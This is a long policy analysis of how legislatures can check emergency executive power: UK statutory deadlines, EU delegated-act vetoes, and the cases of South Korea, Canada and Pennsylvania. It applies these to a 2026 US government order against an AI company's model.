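The power to amend the regulations would let the two Houses, for instance, keep a ban on an AI model but exempt hospitals that depend on it. Under most other procedures, legislators can only accept or reject the whole text.

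The deadline still applies during a recess. If either House is not due to sit within five days of the government making the regulations, its Speaker must arrange for it to meet in that time. Sinclair, writing for the Legal Action Group, pointed out that the Coronavirus Act 2020 has no such rule. Canada's Emergencies Act likewise requires ministers to ask Parliament to confirm an emergency that has already begun.

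The main gap is that ministers may make new regulations after the old ones lapse or Parliament rejects them. Ministers would face another vote within days, so they could not easily do this repeatedly, but a company might stay offline in the meantime.

### Could the act reach an AI model or a data centre?

The act doesn't mention AI, but its wording is broad enough to cover many AI emergencies. Its definition of an emergency would clearly include an AI system disabling hospital networks or payment systems. The emergency can begin outside the United Kingdom, so it wouldn't matter if the model ran on American servers.

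The government could then ban companies from offering the model in Britain, because emergency regulations may prohibit "specified activities". It could give a minister the power to issue written or oral orders to the operator. It could also requisition a data centre, with or without compensation.

Emergency regulations would be harder to justify for a model that has not yet harmed anyone. In a dispute like the one over Anthropic's models, a British minister would have needed to be satisfied that an emergency was at least about to occur, and that conclusion would have been difficult to defend when the facts were so contested.

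Enforcement might be a problem too. The regulations must specify the parts of the United Kingdom where they apply, so they probably would not let a minister switch off a server abroad. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying them is three months, and any fine must stay within a limit set for magistrates' courts. These penalties are much lighter than the powers they support, though a large AI company would probably comply anyway.

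### Why ministers have never used it

The Cabinet Office confirmed in July 2026 that no government had used these powers. It said governments usually rely on emergency laws written for a particular sector, such as energy or water, because officials and companies already know how those laws work.

The pandemic was the most obvious opportunity to use the 2004 act, but ministers imposed England's lockdowns under a public health law from 1984. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) sets out their reasons. Michael Gove, then a cabinet minister, said the act was for a "bolt from the blue", whereas the government had watched the pandemic develop. Lord Bethell, a health minister, said that using the act would have invited a legal challenge that might well have succeeded.

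Lawyers who gave evidence to the committee pointed out a more specific obstacle: the government cannot use the 2004 act if it already has an equivalent power that it can use without risking serious delay. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, was not persuaded by the government's explanation. Many other witnesses thought ministers had avoided the scrutiny the 2004 act would have required.

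Whatever their motive, ministers avoided the seven-day deadline, the 30-day limit and the risk of amendments by choosing a different statute. The same could happen with AI. A strict deadline in one law achieves little if the executive can take the same action under a law with a looser deadline or none, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic.

The 2004 act may be easier to use against an AI model than it was against a virus, since Britain has no established emergency law for AI. That would change if Parliament created a specific shutdown power, as a 2026 amendment proposed. The official pandemic inquiry has recommended reviewing whether the act could serve as a stopgap early in a serious emergency, until Parliament passes a more specific law.

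### How 28 days became 54

Ministers used the made affirmative procedure for the lockdowns. Under this procedure, regulations take effect once a minister has signed them, but lapse unless Parliament approves them within a set period, usually 28 or 40 days. Ministers also use it outside crises. For example, UK Parliament's *Approval period ends* lists a set of corporation tax regulations whose approval period ended in January 2026.

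Section 45R of the *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984* lets a minister make regulations before Parliament has approved a draft. The minister only has to declare that, in their opinion, the matter is too urgent to wait. Both Houses must then approve the regulations within 28 days, counting the day the minister makes them. If either House votes against them, they end that day.

Days do not count toward the deadline while Parliament is dissolved or between sessions, or while both Houses are adjourned for more than four days. If a minister made regulations on the first day of a six-week recess, they could stay in force for ten weeks without a vote.

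The first English lockdown shows how much this matters. The dates below come mainly from UK Parliament's *Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) Regulations 2020* (2020), the official record of the regulations' passage.

| Date in 2020 | Days in force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 0 | The health secretary makes the regulations, which take effect and go to Parliament the same day |
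| 21 April | 26 | Parliament returns; the health secretary makes the first amendments |
| 22 April | 27 | The first amendments take effect |
| 4 May | 39 | The Commons debates and approves the regulations |
| 12 May | 47 | The Lords debates them; the government makes the second amendments |
| 13 May | 48 | The second amendments take effect |
| 14 May | 49 | The Lords approves the original regulations |
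| 18 May | 53 | The 28-day approval period ends |
| 4 July | 100 | New regulations replace them |

The 28-day period covered 54 calendar days because 26 days of recess did not count. If every day had counted, the regulations would have lapsed at the end of 22 April. Parliament met the legal deadline with four days to spare, but by then the regulations had been in force for about half the time they would eventually last.

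Ministers also changed the rules while Parliament was still considering them. The *Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) (England) (Amendment) Regulations 2020* took effect at 11 am on 22 April, and Parliament received the text 90 minutes later. The *(Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2020* took effect the day before the Lords approved the original regulations.

The debates were short. According to Hansard (2020), the official record of Parliament, the minister had 12 minutes to present the regulations in the Commons and backbenchers had five minutes each. Justin Madders, speaking for the opposition, said "a couple of hours' debate" after several weeks could not be enough in future, but his party did not oppose the regulations.

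In the Lords, the minister began by describing changes that the prime minister had already announced, according to that day's Hansard (2020). He also apologized that the government's explanatory note had given Parliament's deadline as 20 days instead of 28. Lord Hunt passed on a suggestion from the civil liberties group Liberty that ministers remake the rules under the 2004 act, so that Parliament would have to look at them regularly.

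The next table compares what happened with what the 2004 act would have required if ministers had made and laid the same regulations on 26 March.

| | Under the 2004 act | Under the 1984 act |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament had to meet | By 30 March | No requirement; it returned on 21 April |
| Deadline for approval by both Houses | 1 April | 18 May |
| Expiry if both Houses approved | 24 April at the latest | Six months, a period the minister chose |
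| Could Parliament amend the text? | Yes | No |

The 2004 act would also have had drawbacks. The Constitution Committee noted that ministers would have had to remake every set of rules each month, which might have given Parliament more regulations than it could handle. The 2004 act also gives ministers much broader powers than the 1984 act. The committee still concluded that using the 2004 act at the start, even temporarily, could have improved parliamentary oversight.

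### What happened to 118 urgent instruments

Ministers laid 582 pieces of Covid-related secondary legislation before Parliament between January 2020 and early March 2022, according to the Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard* (2022). Only 44 needed approval before becoming law. Another 118 used the made affirmative procedure, 100 of them under the urgent power in the 1984 act.

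Most of the others (417) were subject to a disapproval rule, under which they stood unless either House voted against them within 40 days, again not counting recesses of more than four days. An approval deadline therefore covered only about one in five of the measures.

The Hansard Society's list includes no measure that either House voted down. The only one that lapsed for want of a vote was a set of self-isolation regulations from late 2021, which nobody scheduled for approval in time because of a "clerical oversight". The government had to replace them in January 2022. The lapse still shows that the deadline was binding, since the regulations ended even though no majority had opposed them.

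It is harder to say how late the votes usually came. In one example from the Constitution Committee, the fourth set of amendments to the first lockdown was already in force when Parliament debated the third, so legislators were voting on a version of the law that had already been changed. Hogarth's *The government must provide greater clarity and allow for regular scrutiny* called it "extraordinary" that the lockdown laws had been in force for so long before Parliament voted on them.

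Ministers also used the urgent procedure when they had time to seek Parliament's approval first. On 11 May 2020 they first advised people to wear face coverings, but they did not require them on public transport until 15 June. Parliament could have debated a draft during those roughly five weeks, but the government made the rules first and asked for approval afterwards. The committee blamed poor planning for many such cases.

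### The EU's working legislative veto

The European Union's legislators can veto executive rules, a power that closely resembles the one the US Supreme Court struck down in 1983. EU laws often let the European Commission, the EU's executive, fill in or update less essential parts of a law through rules called delegated acts. Normally the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have two months to object, and the act takes effect only if neither does. The Council of the EU's *Implementing and delegated acts* adds that either institution can withdraw the Commission's power altogether at any time.

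Some EU laws also allow an urgency procedure for delegated acts. *Delegated powers, implementing powers and final provisions* gives a typical clause, under which an act enters into force without delay and continues to apply unless Parliament or the Council objects, in which case the Commission must repeal it. Either institution can therefore end an urgent measure alone, without the executive's agreement. The EU can do this because its treaty expressly allows legislators to attach a right of objection when they delegate power. The US Constitution instead requires Congress to present such a measure to the President, who can veto it.

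The right to object still depends on a vote, and the threshold is high. An objection in the European Parliament needs a majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the Commission. Members fell short of the 353 votes they needed to block a regulation classifying some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments, EU Law Live reported. The Council needs a qualified majority of governments, so a few objecting countries are not enough.

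*Executive Accountability in Times of Crisis* (Gallinella, 2025) identifies ten delegated acts that the Commission adopted under the urgency procedure during the pandemic, some of which were in force within two weeks of the start of talks. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected to any of them. Gallinella suggests that legislators either trusted the Commission or had fallen into a habit of "bureaucratic collusion" that also exists in normal times. Another explanation is that the acts were mostly technical and may have given legislators little to object to. Six other Covid-related acts took effect early because legislators confirmed in advance that they would not object, so the Commission could act quickly without postponing the review.

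These rights would be of little help against an order to take an AI model offline. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission use delegated acts to update parts of the law, such as the list of high-risk uses and the thresholds for identifying the most powerful general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council have three months to object before an update takes effect, which can be extended by another three. The Act has no urgency procedure for these updates. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine it for refusing. Parliament and the Council cannot veto that request, because their veto applies to delegated acts, which are rules of general application, and the request is a decision about one company.

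### A late vote on a fixed text

The main criticism of approval deadlines is that legislators vote late on a text they cannot change. Tom Hickman, a public law barrister and professor, argued that rejection was never realistic during the pandemic because nobody knew what would happen if a House rejected amendments that later amendments had already altered. He added that no responsible legislator would risk the legal chaos. The Constitution Committee warned in 2018 that without a real risk of defeat or a power to amend, Parliament does little more than rubber-stamp regulations.

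An AI emergency order could raise the same difficulty. If the executive had changed the list of permitted users twice before the vote, legislators might not know whether rejecting the first order would restore everyone's access to the model. A deadline works best when one vote decides whether the whole restriction continues.

The power to amend would help with this, and Parliament can use it quickly. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in three sitting days, yet MPs still secured several changes, including protection for religious burial practices after 100 of them backed a colleague's concerns. This suggests Parliament could amend an order on AI within a seven-day deadline, although members would probably need technical advice to do it well.

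Defenders reply that deadlines make ministers justify themselves, even if nobody expects the government to lose. Lord Bethell, a minister asking the Lords for approval, told them that "these debates influence the choices made in policy development", but he had a reason to say so. Better evidence comes from September 2020, when the Coronavirus Act was due for the vote it needed every six months to stay in force. Sir Graham Brady, a Conservative MP, proposed an amendment that would have required votes before new nationwide rules took effect.

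The Speaker did not allow a vote on the amendment, but criticized ministers for showing "total disregard" for the Commons. That same day, the health secretary promised that Parliament would vote in advance on significant national measures "wherever possible". Ministers made this concession while seeking a majority that they needed on a fixed date. But the promise left them wide discretion, and the Constitution Committee was still asking for stricter rules nine months later.

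British governments usually have a majority in the Commons, so the lack of rejections is weak evidence of how a deadline would work against an executive without a majority.

The length of the deadline matters more for AI than it did for the lockdowns. If a seven-day deadline had applied to the Anthropic order and the administration had laid it before the legislature on 12 June, the order would have lapsed at the end of 18 June unless the legislature approved it. Four House members wrote that day to ask which laws the Commerce Department was relying on. To keep the order in force, the administration would have had to give its reasons by then or count on its party's majority to approve the order without them.

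A 28-day deadline would have run until 9 July and a 40-day deadline until 21 July, even without a recess. The Constitution Committee wanted Parliament to vote within 21 days of emergency regulations taking effect. That is much shorter than the 49 days Parliament took to vote on the first lockdown, but three days longer than the Anthropic shutdown.

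## When has a legislature ended an emergency within hours or days?

In December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the president declared it, and the cabinet lifted it before dawn. Canada's government ended an emergency after nine days in 2022, shortly after the House of Commons had voted to keep it. Pennsylvania's legislature tried to end its governor's pandemic emergency in 2020 but failed because the governor could veto the vote. It succeeded a year later, after voters had removed the veto. Almost none of the conditions that made the Korean vote possible were present for the US order against Anthropic in June 2026.

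### Six hours of martial law in Seoul

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 10:29 pm on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition of plotting rebellion. No South Korean president had declared martial law since 1980. Yoon was angry that the opposition, which held a majority in the National Assembly, had cut the budget and repeatedly tried to impeach officials.

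Under the constitution, the president must end martial law if a majority of all members of the Assembly demands it. That takes 151 of the 300 members, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The president has no veto, and the rule sets no waiting period.

Getting 151 members into the chamber was the hard part. Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to enter the main building. The head of the national police ordered a complete blockade after Yoon called him six times. Some members climbed over the wall and others never got in, according to the Constitutional Court's later verdict, translated in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. JURIST's *South Korea constitutional court confirms impeachment of president Yoon Suk Yeol* (2025) reports that the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, live-streamed himself jumping a fence to reach the building. Protesters and members' aides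 tried to keep the soldiers out, according to OPB's *South Korea's lawmakers vote to lift president's martial law declaration* (2024).

At about 1 am, all 190 members who had reached the chamber voted to end martial law. Radio Pakistan reported that 172 came from opposition parties and 18 from Yoon's own, so the opposition could have won alone. But the motion would have failed if troops had kept out 40 of the 190, and Yoon seems to have understood this. The Constitutional Court found that he told a senior army commander that the Assembly appeared to lack a quorum, and that he ordered troops to break down the doors and drag out the people inside.

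The Speaker's office said that martial law was void once the motion passed, according to Bernama's *South Korean Parliament Votes Unanimously to Lift Martial Law* (2024). But only the president can formally lift it, as Son points out in *Constitutional amendment on martial law powers fails in South Korea* (2026). Yoon accepted the Assembly's demand, and his cabinet lifted martial law at about 4:30 am, according to *South Korea lifts martial law decree after lawmakers vote against it* (2024). If he had refused, the Assembly would have been legally in the right but would have needed soldiers and police to take its side.

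The Constitutional Court credited the speed of the vote to citizens who resisted and to troops and police who carried out their orders only passively, so a clear rule was necessary but probably not enough.

### Punishing the blockade and rewriting the rule

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025. It held that he had sent troops to stop the Assembly's members from voting, which violated the Assembly's right to demand an end to martial law. His lawyers had argued that martial law ended too quickly to do any damage, but the court did not accept this as a reason to dismiss the case.

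Criminal courts have since given former president Yoon several sentences. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, finding that he had meant to paralyse the Assembly (Connor, 2026, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*). The Seoul High Court will rule on his appeal on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have asked for the death penalty (EconoTimes, 2026, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*).

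In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for Yoon, whose offences included denying cabinet members their right to deliberate before he declared martial law (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). On 4 December 2026, in a different case, the Seoul High Court sentenced him to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times, 2026, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*).

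These sentences give future presidents a strong reason not to obstruct the Assembly. They have little bearing on an AI order, because an executive could keep one in force without breaking any criminal law.

Legislators have also tried to make the right safer to use. A July 2025 amendment to the Martial Law Act bans soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the Speaker's approval, according to International IDEA's *Government revises martial law rules to limit executive overreach* (2025). The rule is sensible, but it depends on soldiers and police obeying it even if a president orders them to break it.

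A more ambitious constitutional amendment failed in May 2026. It would have cancelled martial law immediately if the Assembly voted against martial law or did not approve it within 48 hours (Kim and Shim, 2026). A constitutional amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all sitting members, which was then 191 of 286, and then approval in a referendum. Only 178 members were present because Yoon's former party, the People Power Party, boycotted the vote.

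The party objected that the proposal was incomplete and that its sponsors had timed the referendum to coincide with the June local elections, but said it did not oppose constitutional revision itself (The Korea Times, *Constitutional revision drive stalls as PPP boycotts Assembly vote*, 2026). In July a new Speaker proposed preparing another amendment in 2027 (Ryu and Choi, *Korea's national assembly speaker proposes constitutional amendment on martial law*, 2026).

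Under the existing rule, a president can keep martial law in force by keeping members out of the chamber. The proposed 48-hour deadline would have ended martial law in that case, because members could not have voted for it. The drawback is that martial law would also have ended if an enemy attack stopped the Assembly from meeting, just when the country might need it.

### Canada's emergency outlasts one vote but not the next

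Under Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, ministers who declare an emergency must put a motion to confirm it before each House within seven sitting days. If either House rejects the motion, the emergency ends that day. The deadline applies only to presenting the motion, so an emergency does not lapse because a House is still debating it. Either House can later revoke a confirmed emergency.

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government used the act for the first time on 14 February 2022. Protesters against Covid-19 rules had blocked border crossings with trucks and paralysed much of central Ottawa. The emergency powers took effect immediately.

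Canada's *House of Commons Debates* (2022) records that the Commons debated the motion over the weekend and met again at 7 am on Monday 21 February, a public holiday in Ontario. It confirmed the emergency that day by 185 to 151. The emergency would have ended that day if 18 members had switched sides. Trudeau's Liberals did not have a majority, so the result depended on the left-leaning New Democratic Party. Its leader, Jagmeet Singh, supported the motion but said his party would withdraw its support once it decided the powers were no longer necessary.

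National Observer reported signs that the government had made the motion a matter of confidence, so a defeat could have brought it down. That would have made it harder for members to vote on the emergency alone, because a member who thought the powers were excessive but did not want an election during a crisis would have had a reason to approve them.

Immediately after the vote, Candice Bergen, interim leader of the opposition Conservatives, proposed revoking the emergency, but the motion was out of order, according to *Emergencies Act passes crucial House of Commons vote with NDP support*.

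Trudeau revoked the emergency himself on 23 February, nine days after the declaration. The Senate of Canada's *Debates of the Senate (Hansard)* (2022) shows that the Senate had met at 9 am that day to continue debating its own confirmation motion, on which it never voted.

The end of the Ottawa protest explains the timing of Trudeau's revocation at least as well as a fear of losing in the Senate. Either way, the act had some effect. Ministers had to defend the emergency in public within days, and a party they depended on had said it would not support the powers for longer than necessary. An executive in that position has good reason to give up the powers once they have served their purpose.

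The act also requires an inquiry after any use of these powers, whatever Parliament decides. In February 2023 the inquiry concluded that the government had met the legal test for declaring an emergency. The Federal Court disagreed in January 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in January 2026. The Commons had confirmed a declaration that the courts later found unlawful. The rulings may restrain a future government, but the first came almost two years after the emergency, too late to change what happened in Ottawa.

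### Pennsylvania votes twice on the same emergency

Governor Tom Wolf of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, declared a disaster emergency over Covid-19 on 6 March 2020. State law allowed the legislature to end it at any time by concurrent resolution. On 9 June the Republican majorities in both chambers passed such a resolution with the support of a few Democrats.

Wolf refused to comply. The legislature had not sent him the resolution to sign or veto, and his office said that only the governor could end the emergency. On 1 July, in *Wolf v. Scarnati*, the state supreme court agreed that the resolution had to go to the governor, much as the US Supreme Court had required for Congress in *Chadha*. The state court wrote that a legislative veto over emergency powers might be good or bad policy, but was "not a constitutional idea under our current Charter". Wolf vetoed the resolution on 14 July, and the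 legislature lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

The ruling left the legislature one way to bypass the governor, which was to propose a constitutional amendment. Such a proposal is one of three kinds of measure that the court said do not need the governor's approval, according to Ballotpedia's *Pennsylvania Question 1, Legislative Resolution to Extend or Terminate Emergency Declaration Amendment*. It must pass in two consecutive legislative sessions and then win a referendum. The state Senate had passed a first version on the same day as the June resolution, according to the Commonwealth Foundation, an advocacy group that criticized Wolf's use of his powers.

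Voters approved two amendments on 18 May 2021, each with about 52% of the vote. One lets a simple majority in each chamber end an emergency without the governor's signature. The other limits an emergency to 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

Pennsylvania's ballot question on ending emergencies was hardly neutral. It described the change as removing "the existing check and balance" of sending a resolution to the governor (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Proposed Constitutional Amendment*, 2021). Only about a quarter of registered voters took part, Spotlight PA (2021) reported.

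The amendments also limit the governor's power to reissue an expired order. The governor may not declare a new emergency on "the same or substantially similar facts and circumstances" unless the legislature approves, according to the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Pennsylvania 2021 SB2 Amended* (2021).

On 10 June 2021, just over three weeks after the referendum gave the legislature this power, the Pennsylvania Senate took up a resolution to end the Covid-19 emergency. The emergency ended that month, having lasted 15 months. The case shows that a legislature can use the new rule to end an emergency, but not that it would do so in the first days of a crisis.

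### The case against a quick termination vote

Gregory Schwab, Pennsylvania's former general counsel, thinks the change was a mistake. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* (2026), he argues that legislatures lack the information and expertise to manage an emergency, and that many cannot meet quickly. Forty states have part-time legislatures whose members often have other jobs. In one of his examples, a wildfire in Montana is still burning when the governor's 21-day emergency expires, but too few legislators can return to the capital to extend it.

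He also objects that termination votes and short deadlines make legislators either keep or end the whole legal basis for a response, without letting them improve it. This is truer of some other states than of Pennsylvania, where the legislature can extend an emergency "in whole or part". In principle, legislators there could keep the powers needed to run hospitals and let the rest lapse.

Schwab points out that governors faced about 1,000 lawsuits and that most governors who stood for re-election during the pandemic won. In his view, voters could judge how governors had used their powers. But neither an election nor most lawsuits would help a company that an order has shut down this week. Schwab would prefer states to call their legislatures into session automatically in an emergency, require more reporting and let legislators review particular orders. Before the pandemic, only the governor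 could call a special session in 14 states, and automatic sessions would solve that problem. But automatic sessions alone would leave legislators in the same position as Pennsylvania's in 2020, who could meet and vote but could not override a veto.

Fifteen states passed laws or constitutional amendments restricting governors' emergency powers, by Schwab's count. In a sixteenth, Michigan, a court reduced the governor's powers instead. A few of the sixteen had results that differ from Pennsylvania's:

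- **Kentucky** did not need a constitutional amendment. The legislature overrode the governor's veto to impose a 30-day limit and give itself the power to end emergencies at any time. The state supreme court let the changes take effect.
- **Michigan's** legislature refused to extend the pandemic emergency under a 1976 law with a 28-day limit, so Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on a 1945 law with no limit. The state supreme court struck down the older law in 2020 by four votes to three. As in Britain, the executive had found a statute with weaker controls, but here it lost the statute.
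- **New York** is the main exception to the partisan pattern. Its Democratic legislature revoked the pandemic powers of a Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo, in 2021, although scandals had weakened him by then.
- **Ohio** gave a standing committee the power to cancel emergency orders. Schwab considers this unconstitutional, and a recent Wisconsin case supports him. In 2025 Wisconsin's supreme court adopted the reasoning of *Chadha* and struck down a committee's power to block agency rules, noting that as few as four legislators could use it.

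The Wisconsin decision is binding only in that state, but it suggests that a small committee, which can meet much faster than a full chamber, is also the kind of body most likely to lose in court.

### Could state legislatures respond to an AI attack?

State legislatures may have a different, largely untested source of emergency power. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier 2024) examines Cold War-era "continuity of government" provisions in 35 state constitutions. Frazier warns that hostile actors have already used AI to disrupt critical infrastructure or may soon do so, and notes that the people most concerned about AI's risks expect that states will eventually have to respond. He writes that scholars have concentrated on governors, although many legislatures gained emergency authority after Covid-19.

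The provisions apply to emergencies resulting from "disasters caused by enemy attack". They give the legislature the power, and an immediate duty, to adopt measures needed to keep state and local government running. A few states let the governor decide whether such an emergency exists. Elsewhere it is unclear who decides, but Frazier, in *States need to define emergency*, thinks it is most likely the legislature, because courts have rarely considered the provisions and have generally deferred to legislators when they did.

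What counts as an enemy attack is harder to say. Voters approved the provisions with nuclear war in mind, and probably took "enemy" to mean another country. Frazier asks whether a cyberattack on infrastructure would count, and whether a terrorist group could be the enemy. An AI system that caused damage without anyone directing it would fit the term even less well. He wants states to clarify or remove the provisions before a crisis, because legislators could otherwise stretch the definitions to suit their politics.

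The provisions would help most if an attack stopped a state government from functioning. They would be much less useful to legislators trying to undo a governor's order against an AI company, because the order is not an enemy attack. No state legislature could use them to cancel a federal order.

### What an AI order might lack

The table compares the three cases with the Anthropic order. Pennsylvania has two columns because the rule changed between its votes.

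| | South Korea, 2024 | Canada, 2022 | Pennsylvania, 2020 | Pennsylvania, 2021 | Anthropic order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the executive announce it publicly? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could a simple majority end it? | Yes, of all members | Yes, in either House | No | Yes, in both chambers | No |
| Could the executive veto the result? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who controlled the legislature? | Opposition | No party had a Commons majority | Opposition | Opposition | President's party |
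| First vote | After 2.5 hours | After 7 days | After 95 days | After 15 months | None |
| Result | Lifted after 6 hours | Executive revoked it after 9 days | Continued | Ended | Executive lifted it after 18 days |

Pennsylvania provides the best evidence on the veto. The same governor faced Republican majorities over the same emergency in 2020 and 2021, and the legislature won only when he could no longer veto its decision. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic had changed by 2021 and voters had just endorsed the legislature's position. Still, the veto clearly stopped the first attempt, and Congress would face the same obstacle if it tried to cancel an AI order by law.

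An opposition majority also mattered. After the Republicans' losses in the midterms, Congress may be more willing from January 2027 to challenge an order from President Trump. A vote against the order would then be easier to win, but its opponents would still be far short of a two-thirds majority.

A legislature must know about an emergency action before it can end it, a condition that is easy to overlook because martial law can hardly be secret. Yoon did not give the Assembly the notice the law required, but its members had heard the news on television. In June 2026 Congress learned of the order mainly because Anthropic announced it, and the letter itself was not public for another four days. If a company says nothing, or the government forbids it to speak, legislators may not know there is anything to reverse.

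Korean legislators also faced an unusually simple question. Martial law banned the Assembly's own activities, so its members had a personal stake in ending it and could see all the evidence they needed for themselves. Members of Canada's Parliament had watched the protests for weeks, yet the inquiry and the courts later disagreed about whether the emergency was justified. An order against an AI model would be harder to judge than either, because legislators would have to decide how dangerous the model was from technical evidence that the government and the company might both want to keep private.

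The executive also needs fewer people to carry out an AI order. Yoon's plan depended on hundreds of soldiers and police officers, and their reluctance gave the Assembly time to vote. The Commerce Department only needed to send a letter to a company that was willing to comply.

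## Why do legislatures so rarely reverse emergency action?

Legislatures rarely reverse emergency action mainly because the executive's own party usually supports it. In the United States, a president can veto a vote to end an emergency, and needs just over a third of one house to sustain the veto. Legislators may also lack the evidence to judge an order, or fear blame if they end it and harm follows. The executive may avoid actions it expects the legislature to reverse, so a low number of reversals doesn't prove that a reversal right is useless. But US presidents have kept emergencies going after majorities in both houses voted to end them, so Congress's current right does not seem to deter them much.

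### Party loyalty

James Madison expected Congress and the president to check each other because each would defend its own powers. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", a 2006 article by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that competition between parties has largely replaced this rivalry. When one party controls both branches, they wrote, Congress's interest in its own power is too weak to restrain the president. One party has controlled both more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. Courts are unlikely to restrain the president instead, because judges generally uphold what Congress has authorized or silently accepted.

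The best-known investigations of presidents fit this account. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* points out that Democrats controlled Congress and Republicans held the White House during Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying, and the Iran-Contra hearings. However, these inquiries dealt with past abuses, so they are weak evidence that an opposition Congress would end an emergency order within weeks.

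Party loyalty also varies widely between emergencies. In 2019 a Republican-majority Senate voted to end President Trump's border emergency, but in 2025 no Republican senator voted to end his energy emergency. Elinson (2023) argues in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* that scholars have paid too little attention to such splits within parties. He adds that opposition majorities have not mounted a sustained defence of Congress's powers either.

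The 2008 financial crisis is a more striking exception. President George W. Bush's Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets, and the House rejected the first version of the bill on 29 September. Only a third of Republicans voted for it, compared with 60% of Democrats, according to a press report cited in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (Posner and Vermeule, 2009).

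The Treasury needed a majority to get its money, so a revolt in the president's party was enough to stop the bill. Such a revolt achieves much less against an emergency the president has already declared, as the border vote showed. Almost any president can find enough loyal senators to sustain a veto, even when the other party controls Congress, so fairly modest party loyalty is enough to keep the emergency in force.

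Levinson and Pildes suggest giving the minority party some of the majority's tools for investigating the executive, such as the power to demand documents. This could have helped members of Congress in June 2026, when they were asking the Commerce Department for the evidence behind its order, but it would not have given them the votes to end the order.

### Evidence that legislators cannot see

Posner and Vermeule found that legislators faced a similar problem after the September 2001 attacks and in the 2008 financial crisis. The threat was complex, and perhaps only experts with security clearances or inside information could really understand it. Those experts disagreed and could not explain their views adequately to politicians. Legislators who knew how little they understood gave the executive most of what it asked for.

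Bolton and Thrower argue in *Checks in the Balance* that legislatures with little staff or money struggle to oversee the executive, even when they have the formal powers to do so.

Legislatures have even less information in an AI emergency, because the government may classify its evidence and the company controls the model. In the Anthropic dispute, the government centre that tested the safeguards belonged to the department that had issued the order, and Congress had no tests of its own.

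In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes a Congressional AI Research Office to deal with this. The majority and minority parties would each have their own staff, so that each had advisers it trusted, and would share some non-partisan staff. Some staff would hold security clearances and work on secure computers. O'Keefe wants the office to assess AI systems that the government plans to use, but the same staff could examine a model that the government has shut down. Congress would have to arrange their access to the model in advance.

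Lack of information does not explain most past failures to reverse emergency action. Legislators could easily see the effects of the Canada tariffs, and House leaders still blocked a vote on that emergency for most of a year. Ignorance probably matters most in the first days of a technical emergency, when legislators who can't judge the evidence have an easy reason to follow their party.

### Blame for ending an order too soon

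A cautious legislator has a reason to leave an emergency order in place. If Congress votes to put a model back online and criminals use it the following week to attack a hospital, the public record shows which members voted to lift the order. If Congress leaves an unnecessary order in place, the company and its customers suffer, but voters are unlikely to hold any particular member responsible.

Posner and Vermeule cite a similar argument by the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige, who wrote that legislators fail to check presidents partly because they want to avoid blame when things turn out badly.

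After the House rejected the bailout in 2008, share prices fell sharply, and Congress soon passed a revised bill. Members may have feared blame for a financial collapse, but the drop in prices may also have convinced them that the danger was real. The revised bill added new oversight rules and unrelated tax breaks, which probably won some votes.

Fear of blame is hard to test as an explanation because legislators who vote to keep an order will cite the danger to the public rather than to their own careers. It would also work differently where an order lapses unless the legislature approves it by a deadline. Doing nothing then becomes the risky choice, so a cautious legislator will tend to vote yes. In Britain, no pandemic measure was voted down, which is consistent with this.

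### Does law restrain the executive, or only politics?

Posner and Vermeule doubt that any statute can do much to restrain the executive in an emergency. They argue that legislators have little reason to spend time on emergency rules before a crisis. Legislators occasionally pass such rules after a scandal, as Congress did with the National Emergencies Act after Watergate, but then public anger fades, the coalition behind the law breaks up, and Congress stops enforcing it.

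Once a crisis begins, a legislature is too large and slow to manage it. Posner and Vermeule borrow the German jurist Carl Schmitt's phrase that legislatures and courts "come too late". The executive acts first, often under an old statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. In 1933, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt used the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to regulate banks. The Commerce Department's use of export-control law against Anthropic fits this pattern.

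US states recently went through the stage of public anger. At least 47 states considered limits on governors' emergency powers between 2020 and 2022, and more than two dozen approved some, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in Reason. If Posner and Vermeule are right, legislators will have lost interest in enforcing many of these limits by the next emergency.

In their 2010 book *The Executive Unbound*, Posner and Vermeule argue that politics restrains presidents instead. A president needs public trust to win re-election and get things done, and may try to earn it by sharing power with opponents or releasing information. They think even second-term presidents care about their legacy.

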